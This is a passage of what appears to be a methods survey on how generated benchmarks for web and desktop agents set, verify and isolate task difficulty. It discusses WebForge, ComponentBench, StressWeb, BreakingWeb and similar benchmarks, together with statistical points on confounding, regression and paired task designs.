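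Removing broken tasks doesn't change a level's difficulty if the faults occur at random. But complicated sites have more opportunities for faults, and the Validation Agent can also fail on a task that works. As an invented example, if 140 of the 420 Level 3 tasks had a long, complicated form, and half of these passed compared with 80% of the rest, 294 tasks would remain, almost exactly the real number. The share with a complicated form would fall from 33% to 24%, but the remaining tasks would still be labeled Level 3. The difficulty of Level 3 would then depend partly on what the Validation Agent could handle, and a more capable validator would produce a harder Level 3 from the same plans.

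Filtering also changed the mix of domains. At Level 3, 49 of 60 information-retrieval tasks survived but only 35 of 60 consumer tasks, which agents find harder on average. If agents' Level 3 accuracy in each domain matched their overall accuracy in that domain, the new mix would raise average Level 3 accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points. The larger uncertainty is which tasks filtering removed within each domain. Comparing the difficulty vectors of the 326 rejected tasks with those of the 934 that passed could help resolve this.

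### The same workflow with less explicit instructions

In WebForge, a language model states the level for each difficulty dimension, and the rest of the process has to produce a task that matches. Other generators guarantee some of their values because the code that assembles the task allows no others.

*WorkArena++* (Boisvert, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) uses such a guarantee to compare two ways of giving instructions. Its tasks run on ServiceNow, a widely used platform for office work. Each of its 341 workflows has two versions, for a total of 682 tasks. In the Level 2 version, a chat message gives the agent the steps, for example to open the list of expenses, filter it by a given text and delete duplicates. In the Level 3 version of the same workflow, the message only asks the agent to complete a task. The agent has to read a ticket on the screen, which refers it to an article in the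 company's knowledge base with the rules for managing expenses.

Yuan and colleagues say that WorkArena++ controls only the explicitness of instructions. This correctly describes the difference between Levels 2 and 3, but less explicit instructions also make the task harder in other ways. At Level 3, the agent must find another page, pick out the relevant rules and remember them while it works, so the task would probably also score higher on WebForge's jump depth and information complexity.

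The statement doesn't hold for the full scale, which starts at Level 1 with 33 tasks from the earlier WorkArena benchmark. These are single operations, such as sorting a list or filling in a form with given values. A Level 2 task combines several of them. To onboard a new employee, for example, an agent opens the right page, creates a user account, goes to the catalogue, orders a laptop and assigns it to the new user. The scale therefore raises difficulty in two ways. From Level 1 to Level 2 it combines operations, and from Level 2 to Level 3 it makes the instructions less explicit. Yuan and colleagues count only the 682 new tasks, so their comparison leaves out the first way.

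For every task, Boisvert and colleagues also provide a reference script that solves it in the browser. People wrote the scripts for the basic operations, and the scripts for longer workflows combine these. The two versions of a task share a workflow by design, but the design doesn't determine how much harder the less explicit version is.

### Planting items that look like the answer

Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, directly control a numerical dimension of difficulty. Their benchmark, WebStep, has 1,800 tasks on ten self-hosted websites. Each task starts from a template such as "add a bag with these properties to the cart". The generator samples the properties, such as a price of at most $300 and a rating of at least 3.5, then fills the shop with products so that exactly one bag satisfies them all.

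It can also plant up to three hard negatives, which are products that look like the target in the search results but differ in something visible only on their own pages, such as the seller. The number of hard negatives is a difficulty setting with a simple interpretation. With *n* of them, an agent that picks one of the similar bags without opening any is right with probability

1 / (n + 1),

so its chances fall from one in two with a single hard negative to one in four with three. An agent that opens them in random order until it finds the right one opens (n + 2) / 2 pages on average, or 1.5 with one hard negative and 2.5 with three.

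Since the generator has access to every product and rule of the site, it can also derive a reference path. The path applies any search or filter, opens at most two of the hard negatives if the task calls for a comparison, then opens the target and completes the purchase. Chung and colleagues replay every path to confirm that it works. Its length is better understood as the number of steps a careful strategy takes. They describe the path as the shortest solution, but an agent could open the target first by luck and finish sooner.

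Chung and colleagues use this length as a second measure of difficulty. A third measure is where the decisive information appears: in the list itself, behind a search or filter, or on a product's own page. Both follow from the specified task, so nobody has to estimate them.

The planted items make the target harder to find. All six agents were less likely to have the right item open when they made their final choice with three hard negatives than with one. Claude's computer-use agent fell from 98.7% to 89.8%, and Fara, a small model from Microsoft, fell from 64.1% to 32.8%. However, four of the six agents did worse with no hard negatives than with one. Templates without hard negatives name the target outright, and their tasks also differ from the others in other ways, such as workflow length. The number of hard negatives is therefore guaranteed but not enough by itself to rank all the tasks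 by difficulty.

### Levels built from dependent steps

Sampling works well for products with known properties but is harder to apply to open-ended work in a text or image editor. *SoftwareGym* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates 182 complete desktop applications and defines difficulty by how much the steps of a task depend on each other.

Before writing tasks, the generator lists the application's functions and marks those that an agent has used successfully through the interface during testing. Tasks can include only the marked functions. An easy task has one main goal and combines few functions. A normal task combines related operations, at least one of which depends on another. In a hard task, each stage creates something that the next stage needs.

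In a spreadsheet program, for instance, an easy task might be to sort a table by date. A normal task might be to add a column of totals and sort by it. A hard task might be to do the same, then copy the ten largest totals to a new sheet, chart them and export the chart. (These examples are invented.) An error in the totals would carry through to the exported file.

Jin and colleagues forbid the generator from adding unrelated or repeated actions just to make a task harder. This avoids a weakness of simple step counts, which would rate a request to sort ten separate tables as harder than the workflow that ends in a chart. The levels are still inexact, because "limited" composition has no number attached and someone or something has to decide whether a dependency is necessary. A separate check rejects tasks with unsupported functions or a final state that an agent can't reach, but it doesn't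 test whether a task matches its declared difficulty level.

The restriction to tested functions also has a side effect similar to that of WebForge's filter. It excludes functions that the testing agent couldn't operate, perhaps because they required precise dragging, even when a person could use them. Hard tasks are then difficult mainly because they combine functions that an agent can already operate one at a time.

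### Which of WebForge's values could be guaranteed

WebForge could guarantee some of the values that it now only declares. The Generation Agent already records which pages link to each other. If the plan also specified the pages that a solution has to visit, a program could calculate the shortest route through them and reject the site if that route had fewer page changes than the planned level of jump depth requires. The program could also count the venues in the search results and the fields in the booking form, which would have caught the missing email field. It could check the overall level against the vector by counting 2s and 3s, a task that Yuan and colleagues leave to a language model.

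Reasoning difficulty is harder to set in advance, but WebStep's method could cover part of it. The wedding task has three conditions on the date. A generator could fix that number, then sample the price bands and the bloom period so that exactly one date meets all three. Deciding whether combining three conditions from two charts should score 2 or 3 would still require judgement or results from agents.

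## Does the finished task have the difficulty that was planned?

A generator can set the number of pages or conditions in a plan, but the agent works only with the page built from that plan. After WebForge's Plan Agent chose the difficulty vector for the wedding site, the site gained ten pages and an awkward date field, but the vector stayed the same. ComponentBench allows a more direct test of such changes because it rates every task on the same seven dimensions both in the plan and on the working page.

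### How a page departs from its plan

The Invoices task, in which an agent filters one of three similar tables, could change in several ways while a model writes the code. These examples are invented.

| What changes | On the Invoices page | Effect on difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing | The filter menu has wide gaps where the plan asked for narrow ones | Easier to click the right option |
| Clutter | The builder adds a sidebar full of buttons | Harder to find the filters |
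| Hidden panels | The filters end up inside a closed panel | One more thing to open |
| Extra pages | The tables sit behind an overview page | More navigation |
| Shortcuts | A button above the table applies "Late" and "EUR" together | Most of the planned work disappears |
| Bugs | The button that applies the filters does nothing | Nobody can pass |

*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), which rebuilds websites to train agents, reports that two coding tools often stopped before a site fully worked or while critical components were missing. Some open-source models also struggled to find and fix layout problems because they were weak at interpreting images. Such a model could easily get the spacing wrong and fail to detect the error.

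Bugs are especially misleading because they raise the failure rate, just as real difficulty does. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reviewed a sample of failed runs from five benchmarks and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the sample the checker had rejected acceptable work, and in 4.7% the task was broken. One agent on WebArena correctly listed the five required book recommendations and was still marked as failing. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), a human review of 165 tasks, likewise lists exact text matching, output formatting and incomplete state checks among the things that can change a score without changing what the agent achieved.

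These faults affect any difficulty value calculated from results. InfraBench, for instance, gives its highest weight to a check that no attempt passes, whether the check is very hard or broken.

Some WebForge tasks are worth rechecking for this reason. Yuan and colleagues describe 107 of the 934 tasks as the benchmark's hardest frontier because none of the 14 model configurations they tested could solve them. That is plausible for the 69 at Level 3, but 15 of the 107 are Level 1 tasks. On average, 10.4 of the 14 configurations solve a Level 1 task, so if these tasks were all about equally hard, one that no configuration could solve would be extremely rare. The Validation Agent had completed all 15 when given the solution, so they are probably solvable, but they may be much harder than planned or have a wrong stored answer.

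### How ComponentBench plans and builds its tasks

GPT-5.2 Pro wrote the task specifications for ComponentBench, 30 for each of 97 types of control, such as sliders, date pickers and menus. Its instructions were to write ten easy, ten medium and ten hard tasks per type. Easy tasks had to use a control's default settings on a simple page. Hard tasks had to get their difficulty from realistic variations, such as tighter spacing, more clutter, several copies of the same control or nested panels. No task could use tricks such as invisible elements.

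The model also rated each task from 1 to 5 on seven difficulty dimensions, which Guan and colleagues call axes, and justified its ratings.

| Dimension | What a high rating means |
|---|---|
| Precision requirement | The agent must set a value very exactly |
| Target acquisition | The thing to click or drag is hard to hit |
| Density and choice interference | Many options compete for attention |
| Depth and layering | The agent has to open menus or panels to reach the control |
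| Feedback dynamics | The page's response is brief, or mistakes are costly to undo |
| Semantic observability | The page shows little of its current state in text or labels |
| Disambiguation load | Several similar controls are easy to confuse |

Claude Code, a coding agent, then turned the specifications into working pages using three widely used libraries of ready-made controls. Each library has its own default sizes and margins, so the same instruction to make a page "compact" can produce different targets depending on the library.

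Guan and colleagues also used the human recordings to find and correct tasks that were broken or didn't match their specification. They don't say how many they corrected, and elsewhere they write that the recordings revealed no broken, ambiguous or miswired tasks. A person would notice a dead button but might not notice that a target is 40 pixels wide where the plan implied 20, which an automatic measurement could catch.

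### From a recording to a rating

The replay program measures the 24 structural features before and after each action in the recording. To combine features with different units, it first rescales each one to a value between 0 and 1 using min-max normalisation:

f̂ = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Here the minimum and maximum are the ends of the feature's range. The realised score of a task on one dimension is then the weighted average of the features that belong to it:

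s = Σ (w × f̂) / Σ w

Guan and colleagues set every weight w to 1, so the score is a plain average. Fixed cutpoints convert it into a rating from 1 to 5.

Target acquisition makes a convenient example. The feature definitions released with ComponentBench list three features under geometry: the size of the smallest target, the gap between targets, and the Fitts index. The last of these is a standard measure of how hard it is to point at something,

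log₂(D/W + 1),

where D is the distance to the target and W is its width. Suppose that these three features make up the dimension, that the plan rated the Invoices filter menu 4 for target acquisition, and that the coding agent could have built it in two ways. The compact version has a target 20 pixels wide at a distance of 300 pixels, so its Fitts index is log₂(16) = 4. The roomy version has a target 40 pixels wide at a distance of 280 pixels, which gives log₂(8) = 3. All the numbers are invented, and size and gap are reversed so that smaller values score higher.

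| Feature | Range | Compact page | Rescaled | Roomy page | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest target | 10 to 50 px | 20 px | 0.75 | 40 px | 0.25 |
| Gap between targets | 0 to 20 px | 4 px | 0.80 | 16 px | 0.20 |
| Fitts index | 1 to 5 | 4 | 0.75 | 3 | 0.50 |
| **Average** | | | **0.77** | | **0.32** |

With cutpoints at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the compact page gets a 4, as planned, and the roomy page gets a 2. The audit would therefore show that the coding agent made the roomy menu easier to use than planned.

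The result depends on the ranges. If one unusual page in the benchmark had a gap of 200 pixels, the range for that feature would run from 0 to 200, and the two pages would score 0.98 and 0.92 on it. Their averages would rise to 0.83 and 0.56 and their ratings to 5 and 3, although neither page had changed. Keeping the ranges and cutpoints fixed prevents later tasks from shifting old ratings, but it doesn't show that the original boundaries were good. Equal weights can still favor one property. In this example, target width counts twice, once directly and once through the Fitts index.

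### Features that can't reveal a faulty build

Besides those in the example, the sixteen features that the program measures on the rendered page include the number of options, the depth of overlapping panels, the need to scroll, the contrast between text and background, clutter, and the number of copies of the control. The other eight come from metadata about the type of control:

- whether its values are continuous or separate
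- how many values the user sets at once
- the approximate size of its smallest step
- how far off an answer may be
- the kind of feedback it gives
- whether it needs confirmation
- the depth of its scrolling regions
- the kind of surface on which the user has to be precise

A metadata entry describes sliders in general, so it doesn't change when the coding agent builds a particular slider badly. Suppose a slider is 200 pixels long and covers values from 0 to 100, and the plan accepts answers within 1 of the target. The agent being tested has to release the handle within a zone about 6 pixels wide. If the coding agent mistakenly writes a check that accepts answers within 5, the zone grows to 22 pixels and the task becomes much easier. The tolerance recorded for sliders and the realised rating both stay the same.

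This problem probably affects the precision dimension most. ComponentBench's definitions list four features under precision (continuity, number of values, step size and tolerance), all among the eight that the audit takes from metadata. Precision is also the planned dimension most strongly associated with failure, so the audit may be weakest where a faulty build matters most. Measuring these features on the page should be feasible. The definitions already describe reading the step size from the control's settings, and a program could find the real tolerance by submitting values close to the target and recording which pass.

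For disambiguation, the released definitions include how similar the options are, such as two nearly identical colours or labels, but the paper's list of 24 features doesn't. This is one of four differences between the two lists. The audit would still count three tables on the Invoices page even if the builder gave the right one a bright banner to make it easy to find.

### One person's way through the page

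The replay measures the parts of a page that one person's solution reached. ComponentBench's home page, *The UI interactions that still break computer-use agents*, describes the two recordings of each task as "cold and warm", so the second attempt benefits from practice.

Guan and colleagues had two more people solve 278 of the tasks to check whether the original recordings were unusual. Each pair among the three people used the same number of steps on 71% to 84% of the tasks, and their step counts differed by 0.32 to 0.64 on average. A person's step count is therefore a fairly stable measure.

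The other features may be less stable, because two routes of equal length can lead through different parts of a page. For example, a form might let people either type a date or pick it from a calendar. Typing uses one large text field, while the calendar opens a panel with about 30 small, closely spaced targets, so the same task scores higher on depth, density and target acquisition when someone uses the calendar. Even the Fitts index can depend on the route, since one way of measuring the distance starts from the pointer's last position.

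A realised rating describes the structural difficulty of one successful route, which may not be the easiest. An unintended shortcut affects the rating only if the person uses it. If the person overlooks the button that sets both filters at once, the page keeps a high realised rating even though agents can pass with a single click. Agents that work from a text tree may also have shorter routes that someone looking at the screen would never consider.

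One could estimate how much this matters by replaying the three sets of recordings, which cover the same 278 tasks, and counting how often a task's rating changes from person to person. If depth ratings often differed by two levels between people, a two-level difference between the planned depth and the finished task's depth would mean little. Guan and colleagues compare the number of steps but don't report this test.

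### Whether the ratings agree is still unknown

ComponentBench's planned and realised ratings could be used to test whether finished tasks have their planned difficulty, but Guan and colleagues don't report how often the two ratings agree, or whether realised ratings predict failure better than planned ones. The correlations with failure in their paper and on ComponentBench's *Model Comparison* page use only the planned ratings. The data release includes a quality report on the audit, but neither the paper nor the dataset description summarises it.

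The audit's results, together with analyses of failed runs, helped Guan and colleagues choose the interactions for their 912 hard tasks. People needed an average of 5.2 steps for these tasks and 2.7 for the original ones, so the new tasks are longer in practice as well as by design. That comparison covers only length, and the new set concentrates on different controls.

The release allows a fuller comparison, at least for the original 2,910 tasks, because it contains the specifications and the realised scores, both as numbers between 0 and 1 and as ratings from 1 to 5. The share of tasks whose planned and realised ratings match would be easy to calculate but hard to interpret, because it changes when a cutpoint moves. A rank correlation between the planned ratings and the unrounded scores would avoid this problem, because it measures whether tasks with higher planned ratings also tend to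 have higher realised scores.

The comparison should also be made separately for each type of control. Both the planning model and the metadata reflect that sliders require more precision than buttons, so the two ratings would partly agree even if the coding agent had ignored every specification. Among the 30 slider tasks, the metadata is constant, so any agreement has to come from the pages themselves.

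The tasks on which the planned and realised ratings disagree are the most useful for finding out which rating predicts failure better. If agents fail on tasks with a planned rating of 4 and a realised rating of 2 about as often as on tasks where both ratings are 2, the realised rating is the better predictor. If they fail about as often as on tasks where both are 4, the planning model's rating probably reflects a source of difficulty that the 24 features leave out.

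### Relabel, repair or discard

A builder who finds a mismatch first has to work out whether the page or the measurement is wrong. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) warn in *Auditing the Audit* that an audit's implementation can produce its conclusions without anyone noticing. They discuss audits that alter test items to see how scores respond, but the warning applies here too. ComponentBench's audit had three versions before the final one, and each revision could have created some mismatches and removed others. A small shift in a cutpoint can produce a difference of one level, so it would be sensible to ignore those differences and inspect larger ones by hand.

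**Relabelling** keeps the task and replaces the planned rating with the realised one. This takes little work, and the label then describes the page that agents use. But the benchmark loses the balance that planning was meant to give it. ComponentBench has 953 tasks planned as hard, and if 150 of them turned out to be medium, the hard group would shrink by 16%. In WebForge, a corrected vector could also be one of the 568 that don't fit any overall level. Relabelling also doesn't fix a broken task, such as one with a button that doesn't work.

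Repairing the page preserves the planned balance but takes more work. In ComponentBench, a repaired page might need a new human recording and a new replay, because fixing the spacing could push a control off the screen and add scrolling. Repairing a published benchmark also makes old and new scores harder to compare. *Surfer 2* (2025), which presents a computer-use agent, corrected 71 of WebArena's 812 tasks because their labels were wrong. Those corrections alone could change an agent's score by up to 8.7 percentage points.

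The simplest response to a task that doesn't match its plan is to discard it, as Yuan and colleagues did with tasks that failed validation and weren't repaired. But mismatches may be concentrated among ambitious plans. A coding agent that tends to stop early will build a plain button as specified more often than a set of nested panels. Removing every mismatch would then leave a benchmark of tasks that are easy to build, and the hard level would lose some of the interactions it was meant to test.

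A builder can also change the generator so that future tasks are closer to the planned difficulty. *Automating Benchmark Design* (2025) describes a loop called BeTaL that does this. A designer model chooses the generator's parameters, the generator produces problems, and a target model attempts them. The program calculates the gap between the target model's success rate and the desired one, then gives the designer a summary of the previous rounds. If the desired rate is 50% and two rounds give 80% and 45%, the gaps are 30 and 5 points, and the program keeps the parameters from the second round.

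BeTaL tunes its settings to the difficulty observed for one target model, so the tasks may be too easy for the next model. The same loop could use realised ratings instead. The designer would request a rating of 4 for target acquisition, measure the finished pages, and tighten the spacing if they averaged 2. The resulting difficulty wouldn't depend on any particular model. However, the loop could correct only what the audit measures, so it would fix the roomy filter menu but leave the slider's overly generous check unchanged.

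## Can the effect of one difficulty dimension be isolated?

Even if a finished task matches its plan, its ratings don't reveal which difficulty dimension makes agents fail. The obvious way to find out is to group tasks by their level on one dimension and compare accuracy across the groups. Yuan and colleagues did this for all seven WebForge dimensions. Gemini-3-Pro, the most accurate model they tested, had these results:

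| Dimension | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Drop from 1 to 3 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual complexity | 90.8% | 78.9% | 55.8% | 35.0 |
| Jump breadth | 84.8% | 79.9% | 51.2% | 33.6 |
| Reasoning and calculation | 91.4% | 74.6% | 58.3% | 33.1 |
| Information complexity | 84.7% | 75.7% | 53.2% | 31.5 |
| Jump depth | 86.5% | 78.9% | 60.2% | 26.3 |
| Page interaction | 84.0% | 74.9% | 65.0% | 19.0 |
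| Risk factor | 80.6% | 70.3% | 23.1% | 57.5 |

The top row compares 349 tasks that need no visual reasoning with 301 different tasks that need a lot of it. The agent scores 35 points lower on the second group, but the two groups also differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of harder images.

### Why the dimensions rise together

Yuan and colleagues used rank correlations to measure how closely the dimensions are related. A rank correlation is 0 when two dimensions are unrelated and 1 when they put the tasks in the same order. The mean over all pairs is 0.495. The lowest correlation is 0.262, and the highest, between jump depth and reasoning, is 0.754.

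A task with hard images therefore also tends to have more page changes and harder reasoning. If an agent reads the charts correctly but makes an arithmetic mistake, the failure still lowers its accuracy at the hardest visual level and is counted in the 35-point drop.

The level rules contribute to this overlap. A Level 1 task can have no dimension rated 3, a Level 2 task can have at most one, and a Level 3 task must have at least two. The benchmark contains 1,218 ratings of 3. If every plan follows the rules, at most 340 of these come from the 340 Level 2 tasks, so at least 878 come from the 293 Level 3 tasks, an average of at least about three per task. Most ratings of 3 therefore belong to tasks that have two or more of them.

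Yuan and colleagues attribute the correlations to these rules, but the rules probably explain only part of them. If the Plan Agent had picked each vector at random from those allowed at the requested level, the mean correlation would be only about 0.17. The rest presumably comes from how the model plans. It may raise most of the values at once when asked for a hard task, and a task that collects facts from seven pages usually needs some reasoning to combine them.

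### How a dimension with no effect can seem to have one

In this invented example, an agent passes 90% of tasks with easy reasoning and 40% of those with hard reasoning. The images don't affect its pass rate.

| | Simple images | Complex images |
|---|---|---|
| Easy reasoning | 72 of 80 passed (90%) | 18 of 20 passed (90%) |
| Hard reasoning | 8 of 20 passed (40%) | 32 of 80 passed (40%) |
| **All tasks** | **80 of 100 passed (80%)** | **50 of 100 passed (50%)** |

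In every row except the bottom one, the pass rate is the same for simple and complex images. A comparison by visual complexity alone would show only the bottom row, where the pass rate is 30 points lower for complex images. This drop is due to confounding, because image complexity is correlated with reasoning difficulty. When half the tasks are hard on each dimension, as here, the false drop equals the correlation multiplied by the effect of reasoning, or 0.6 × 50 = 30 points.

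### Does each dimension contribute independently?

Yuan and colleagues write that the falling accuracies confirm "each dimension independently contributes to task difficulty". This doesn't follow, because accuracy also falls in the invented example. They acknowledge in the same section that the dimensions are "not fully orthogonal".

Some evidence suggests that the individual dimensions matter beyond the overall level. Gemini-3-Pro solved 86.4% of Level 1 tasks and 58.0% of Level 3 tasks. If only the overall level mattered, its accuracy on any group of tasks should fall between these values, apart from chance. But it solved 90.8% of tasks with the simplest visuals and 91.4% of those with the simplest reasoning. Something about these tasks makes them easier than their overall level suggests, but it could be the visuals, the reasoning or both.

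Another of their experiments shows how hard it is to separate visual difficulty from reasoning difficulty. They reran Gemini-3-Pro on the same tasks with only the text of each page and no screenshots. Its accuracy fell by 3.4 points at the easiest visual level, 22.2 at the middle one and 26.9 at the hardest, as it should if the levels measure visual difficulty. But grouping the same runs by reasoning level gives nearly the same pattern, with losses of 3.7, 22.6 and 23.4 points. Removing screenshots shouldn't make arithmetic much harder, so the pattern probably arises because tasks with hard reasoning also tend to have charts.

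Yuan and colleagues defend their analysis by pointing out that models still have different profiles. Apart from risk, Gemini-3-Pro's largest drop is on visual complexity, whereas Gemini-3-Flash's largest drops are on information complexity and reasoning, at 42.2 points each. Both models attempted the same tasks, so the overlap between dimensions can't by itself explain this difference. But the difference doesn't identify the underlying weakness. If Gemini-3-Flash struggled mainly with long navigation, its accuracy would also fall steeply with reasoning level, because the two are so closely related.

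The difference between the profiles may also be partly due to chance. Gemini-3-Flash's drop on reasoning is about 9 points larger than Gemini-3-Pro's, with a standard error of about 5 points assuming the two models' results are independent. A task-by-task comparison would probably be more precise. The profiles are even less informative for weak models. GPT-5-Nano solves between 0% and 12.6% of tasks at the hardest level of each dimension, so the size of each drop depends mostly on its accuracy at the easiest level.

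### Thirteen tasks at the highest risk level

The largest drop in Gemini-3-Pro's results, 57.5 points, is the least reliable. Only 13 tasks have the hardest level of risk, and the model solved three of them. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from roughly 8% to 50%, and solving one more task would have raised the rate by 7.7 points. Gemini-3-Flash, which is weaker overall, solved five of the 13. Yuan and colleagues note that the small sample partly explains the drop.

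Splitting the tasks further to correct for confounding makes such small groups common. Comparing risk levels among tasks with equally hard reasoning would require dividing the 13 tasks into three groups. Matching on all seven dimensions would spread 934 tasks over 2,187 possible vectors, so most vectors would have no tasks, and the level rules exclude about a quarter of the 2,187 anyway.

### Crossing the dimensions or adjusting for them

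A crossed design prevents confounding by making every combination of levels equally common. In the invented example, the builder would write 50 tasks for each of the four combinations, and the pass rate would be 65% with simple images and 65% with complex ones. A crossed design can also reveal an interaction, where the effect of one dimension depends on the level of another. For instance, complex images might lower the pass rate only a little on their own, but a lot when the agent also has to calculate with the values in them.

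WebForge has seven dimensions with three levels each, so writing ten tasks for every combination would take 21,870 tasks. A standard shortcut is an orthogonal array, a selection of combinations in which each pair of levels on any two dimensions occurs equally often. Eighteen combinations are enough here, so a benchmark of WebForge's size could have about 52 tasks for each. However, interactions between dimensions can then distort the estimated effects of single dimensions. The builder would also have to drop the level rules and write some odd tasks, such as one that crosses seven pages only to read a number on the last.

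Regression works with the tasks that already exist. A logistic regression on all seven dimensions has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₇x₇,

where p is the probability that the agent passes, each x is the task's level on one dimension, and each b is the effect of that dimension when the others stay the same. In the invented example, the coefficient for images would be zero.

Correlated dimensions make the coefficients less precise. If every pair of WebForge dimensions had the mean correlation of 0.495, the 934 tasks would estimate each coefficient about as precisely as 540 tasks with unrelated dimensions. For jump depth and reasoning, the equivalent would be about 400 tasks or fewer. This should be enough for a useful first estimate of the effect of every dimension except risk, and Yuan and colleagues already have the data.

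However, a regression can only adjust for what the vector records, and that doesn't include details like the awkward date field on the wedding site. If long forms tend to have awkward fields, the estimated effect of page interaction will include the failures those fields cause.

### One task on seven versions of a site

The most direct way to isolate one dimension is to use paired tasks, which are identical except for one change. The agent attempts both versions, and the difference between its success rates estimates the effect of the change. Whatever else makes the task hard is the same in both versions, so it cancels out.

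*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to 149 tasks on ten generated websites, including a shop, a calendar and an email service. Each task has a clean version and six altered ones, all with the same instruction, for 1,043 runs per model. A script checks several milestones in each task, and the table gives the mean share that eight models passed.

| Version | What changes | Milestones passed |
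|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | About 54% |
| Noise | The page's code contains hidden elements, decoys and broken-up text | 49.8% |
| Failure | Clicks and text entries fail at random, with a probability of 0.35 | 46.1% |
| Chaos | Elements change size, rotate or move | 45.8% |
| Pop-up | Windows interrupt the task | 43.0% |
| Explicit remap | Some single clicks no longer work and need a double click, and the page explains this | 31.3% |
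| Implicit remap | The same, without an explanation | 26.2% |

The two remapped versions differ only in whether they include the explanation, so removing it lowers scores by about 5 points on average. The drop varies widely between models. It was 10.1 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and only 0.3 for GLM-4.6V, which scored poorly even with the explanation.

Bai and colleagues conclude that agents handle visual noise relatively well but changed interaction rules badly. The individual performance drops are good evidence about the specific changes tested, but the ranking is less certain because it depends on how strong each change was. The researchers tested every change at a moderate setting, and more rotation or a failure probability of 0.6 could have produced a different order.

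The limit of 100 steps, which was the same for both versions, may also have enlarged some of the drops. The models took between 49 and 80 steps on average on the clean sites and between 82 and 98 with implicit remapping, so many of the remapped runs probably reached the limit. Some agents might have worked out the double click with more steps.

### A pair can differ in more than one way

Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) built a larger set of pairs in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*. Their benchmark, BreakingWeb, has 519 tasks on seven self-hosted sites modelled on services such as Gmail and Amazon. Each task has one altered version with the same instruction, starting point and success check. The alteration can be in the site's content, the data on its server, its network responses or the page in the browser. It must be something a competent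 user could notice and work around, such as a temporary error or a false message that a change was saved.

The alterations lowered the pass rates of six agents by 22.9 points on average. People's pass rate on a subset of 140 tasks fell by 10.0 points on their first attempt and 5.7 on an immediate repeat. Unlike in StressWeb, the step limit can't explain much of the agents' drop, because it ended fewer than 1% of runs in either condition.

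Each alteration is labeled with the main ability an agent needs to recover from it, such as grounding (picking out the right item), verification (checking that an action worked) or backtracking. *PrimBench*, which documents an earlier version of the benchmark whose code is called WebStress, states that a drop in performance between the unaltered and altered versions of a task isolates the ability that failed, because everything else stays fixed.

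One of the benchmark's own examples shows why this claim is too strong. The agent has to add the cheapest electronics item to the cart. The altered version adds three nearly identical cables at the same lowest price, $7.99. The site also reports success on the first two attempts to add an item to the cart without adding it. The task is labeled as grounding, but an agent that picks the right cable still fails if it doesn't check the cart. The extra cables also make the instruction ambiguous, since four products are now the cheapest and only one counts as correct.

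About 40% of the alterations combine changes at two or three layers of the site. In a subset of the pairs, the average drop was 4.8 points with only decoys, 51.5 with only false success messages, and 57.1 with both. These groups contain different tasks, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that decoys contribute little when the two occur together. A combined alteration labelled as grounding could therefore measure mostly verification. Yin and colleagues are more cautious than the earlier documentation and use the labels only to organise their catalogue and analysis.

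They also ran a crossed experiment on 60 tasks with three agents, in which each task appeared with decoys, with false success messages, with both and with neither. The estimated interaction was 6.1 points, with a 95% interval from −2.2 to 14.4. Even this controlled experiment was too small to show whether the effects of the two changes simply add up or interact substantially.

The effect of a change is easiest to interpret when the change can be made stronger without altering anything else. When Yin and colleagues raised the number of false success messages from zero to three, the pass rates of all three agents they tested fell at every step. Adding decoy products didn't lower pass rates steadily, because each extra product can also change the layout, the sorting and which product comes first. The lookalike products in WebStep, which plants up to three, could have similar side effects.

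### An effect can depend on what stays fixed

In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) kept the tasks very simple and varied only the apps. The 15 tasks include adding an item to a to-do list and sending a message. The six apps come in eight versions: a default version, three with a different appearance, such as a dark theme, and four with different text, such as a German translation. The researchers ran seven agents more than 10,000 times in total.

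Kimi-VL, a small open model, averaged a success rate of 63% on its best version of the apps and 4% on its worst, excluding tasks it never solved. The direction of an effect can also differ between agents. Across all 15 tasks, switching from English to German reduced Kimi-VL's success rate from 21% to 2% and made almost no difference to UI-TARS, which works from screenshots alone. Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate was higher in German (82%) than in English (75%).

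The dark theme reduced UI-TARS's success rate from 41% to 5% in the main experiment. This seems to be an isolated effect of appearance, but Ullrich and colleagues repeated the comparison at three screen resolutions:

| Screen resolution | Default theme | Dark theme | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 × 1080 | 69% | 6% | −63 |
| 1280 × 720 | 63% | 61% | −2 |
| 480 × 320 | 48% | 47% | −1 |

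The dark theme makes the agent almost useless at the highest resolution but hardly matters at the other two. Each row is a valid paired comparison, so a researcher who tested only one resolution would correctly measure the effect at that resolution, but could be badly wrong about dark themes in general. Pairing removes confounding, but a crossed design like this one is needed to show how far an effect generalises.

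### What pairing costs

Pairing repeats tasks, so Yin and colleagues' 1,038 runs per agent cover 519 tasks instead of 1,038. Studying more dimensions requires more versions of each task. Starting from an easy version and raising each of WebForge's seven dimensions in turn to level 2 and then level 3 takes 15 versions, including the easy one, so 934 runs would cover only 62 different tasks. Results from so few tasks might not hold for other websites or kinds of work.

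In return, each run on paired tasks provides more information about the change. Gemini-3.1-Pro passed 72.1% of BreakingWeb's clean tasks and 44.5% of the altered ones. About 156 tasks went from pass to fail and 13 from fail to pass, which gives the drop of 27.6 points a standard error of about 2.2. Two unrelated sets of tasks would require about 1.8 times as many runs for the same precision. The result for a single pair can change by chance, as the 13 improvements suggest, so the average drop is more reliable than a list of the tasks that went from pass to fail.

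Pairing also makes a benchmark less realistic, because the builder has to control the whole site, which usually means using a copy or a simplified app. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a review of computer-use benchmarks, credits OpenApps with varying appearance and content independently, but notes that its apps lack the depth of real products. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they apply their changes one at a time, whereas a real site may have a shifting layout, a slow response and a pop-up all at once.

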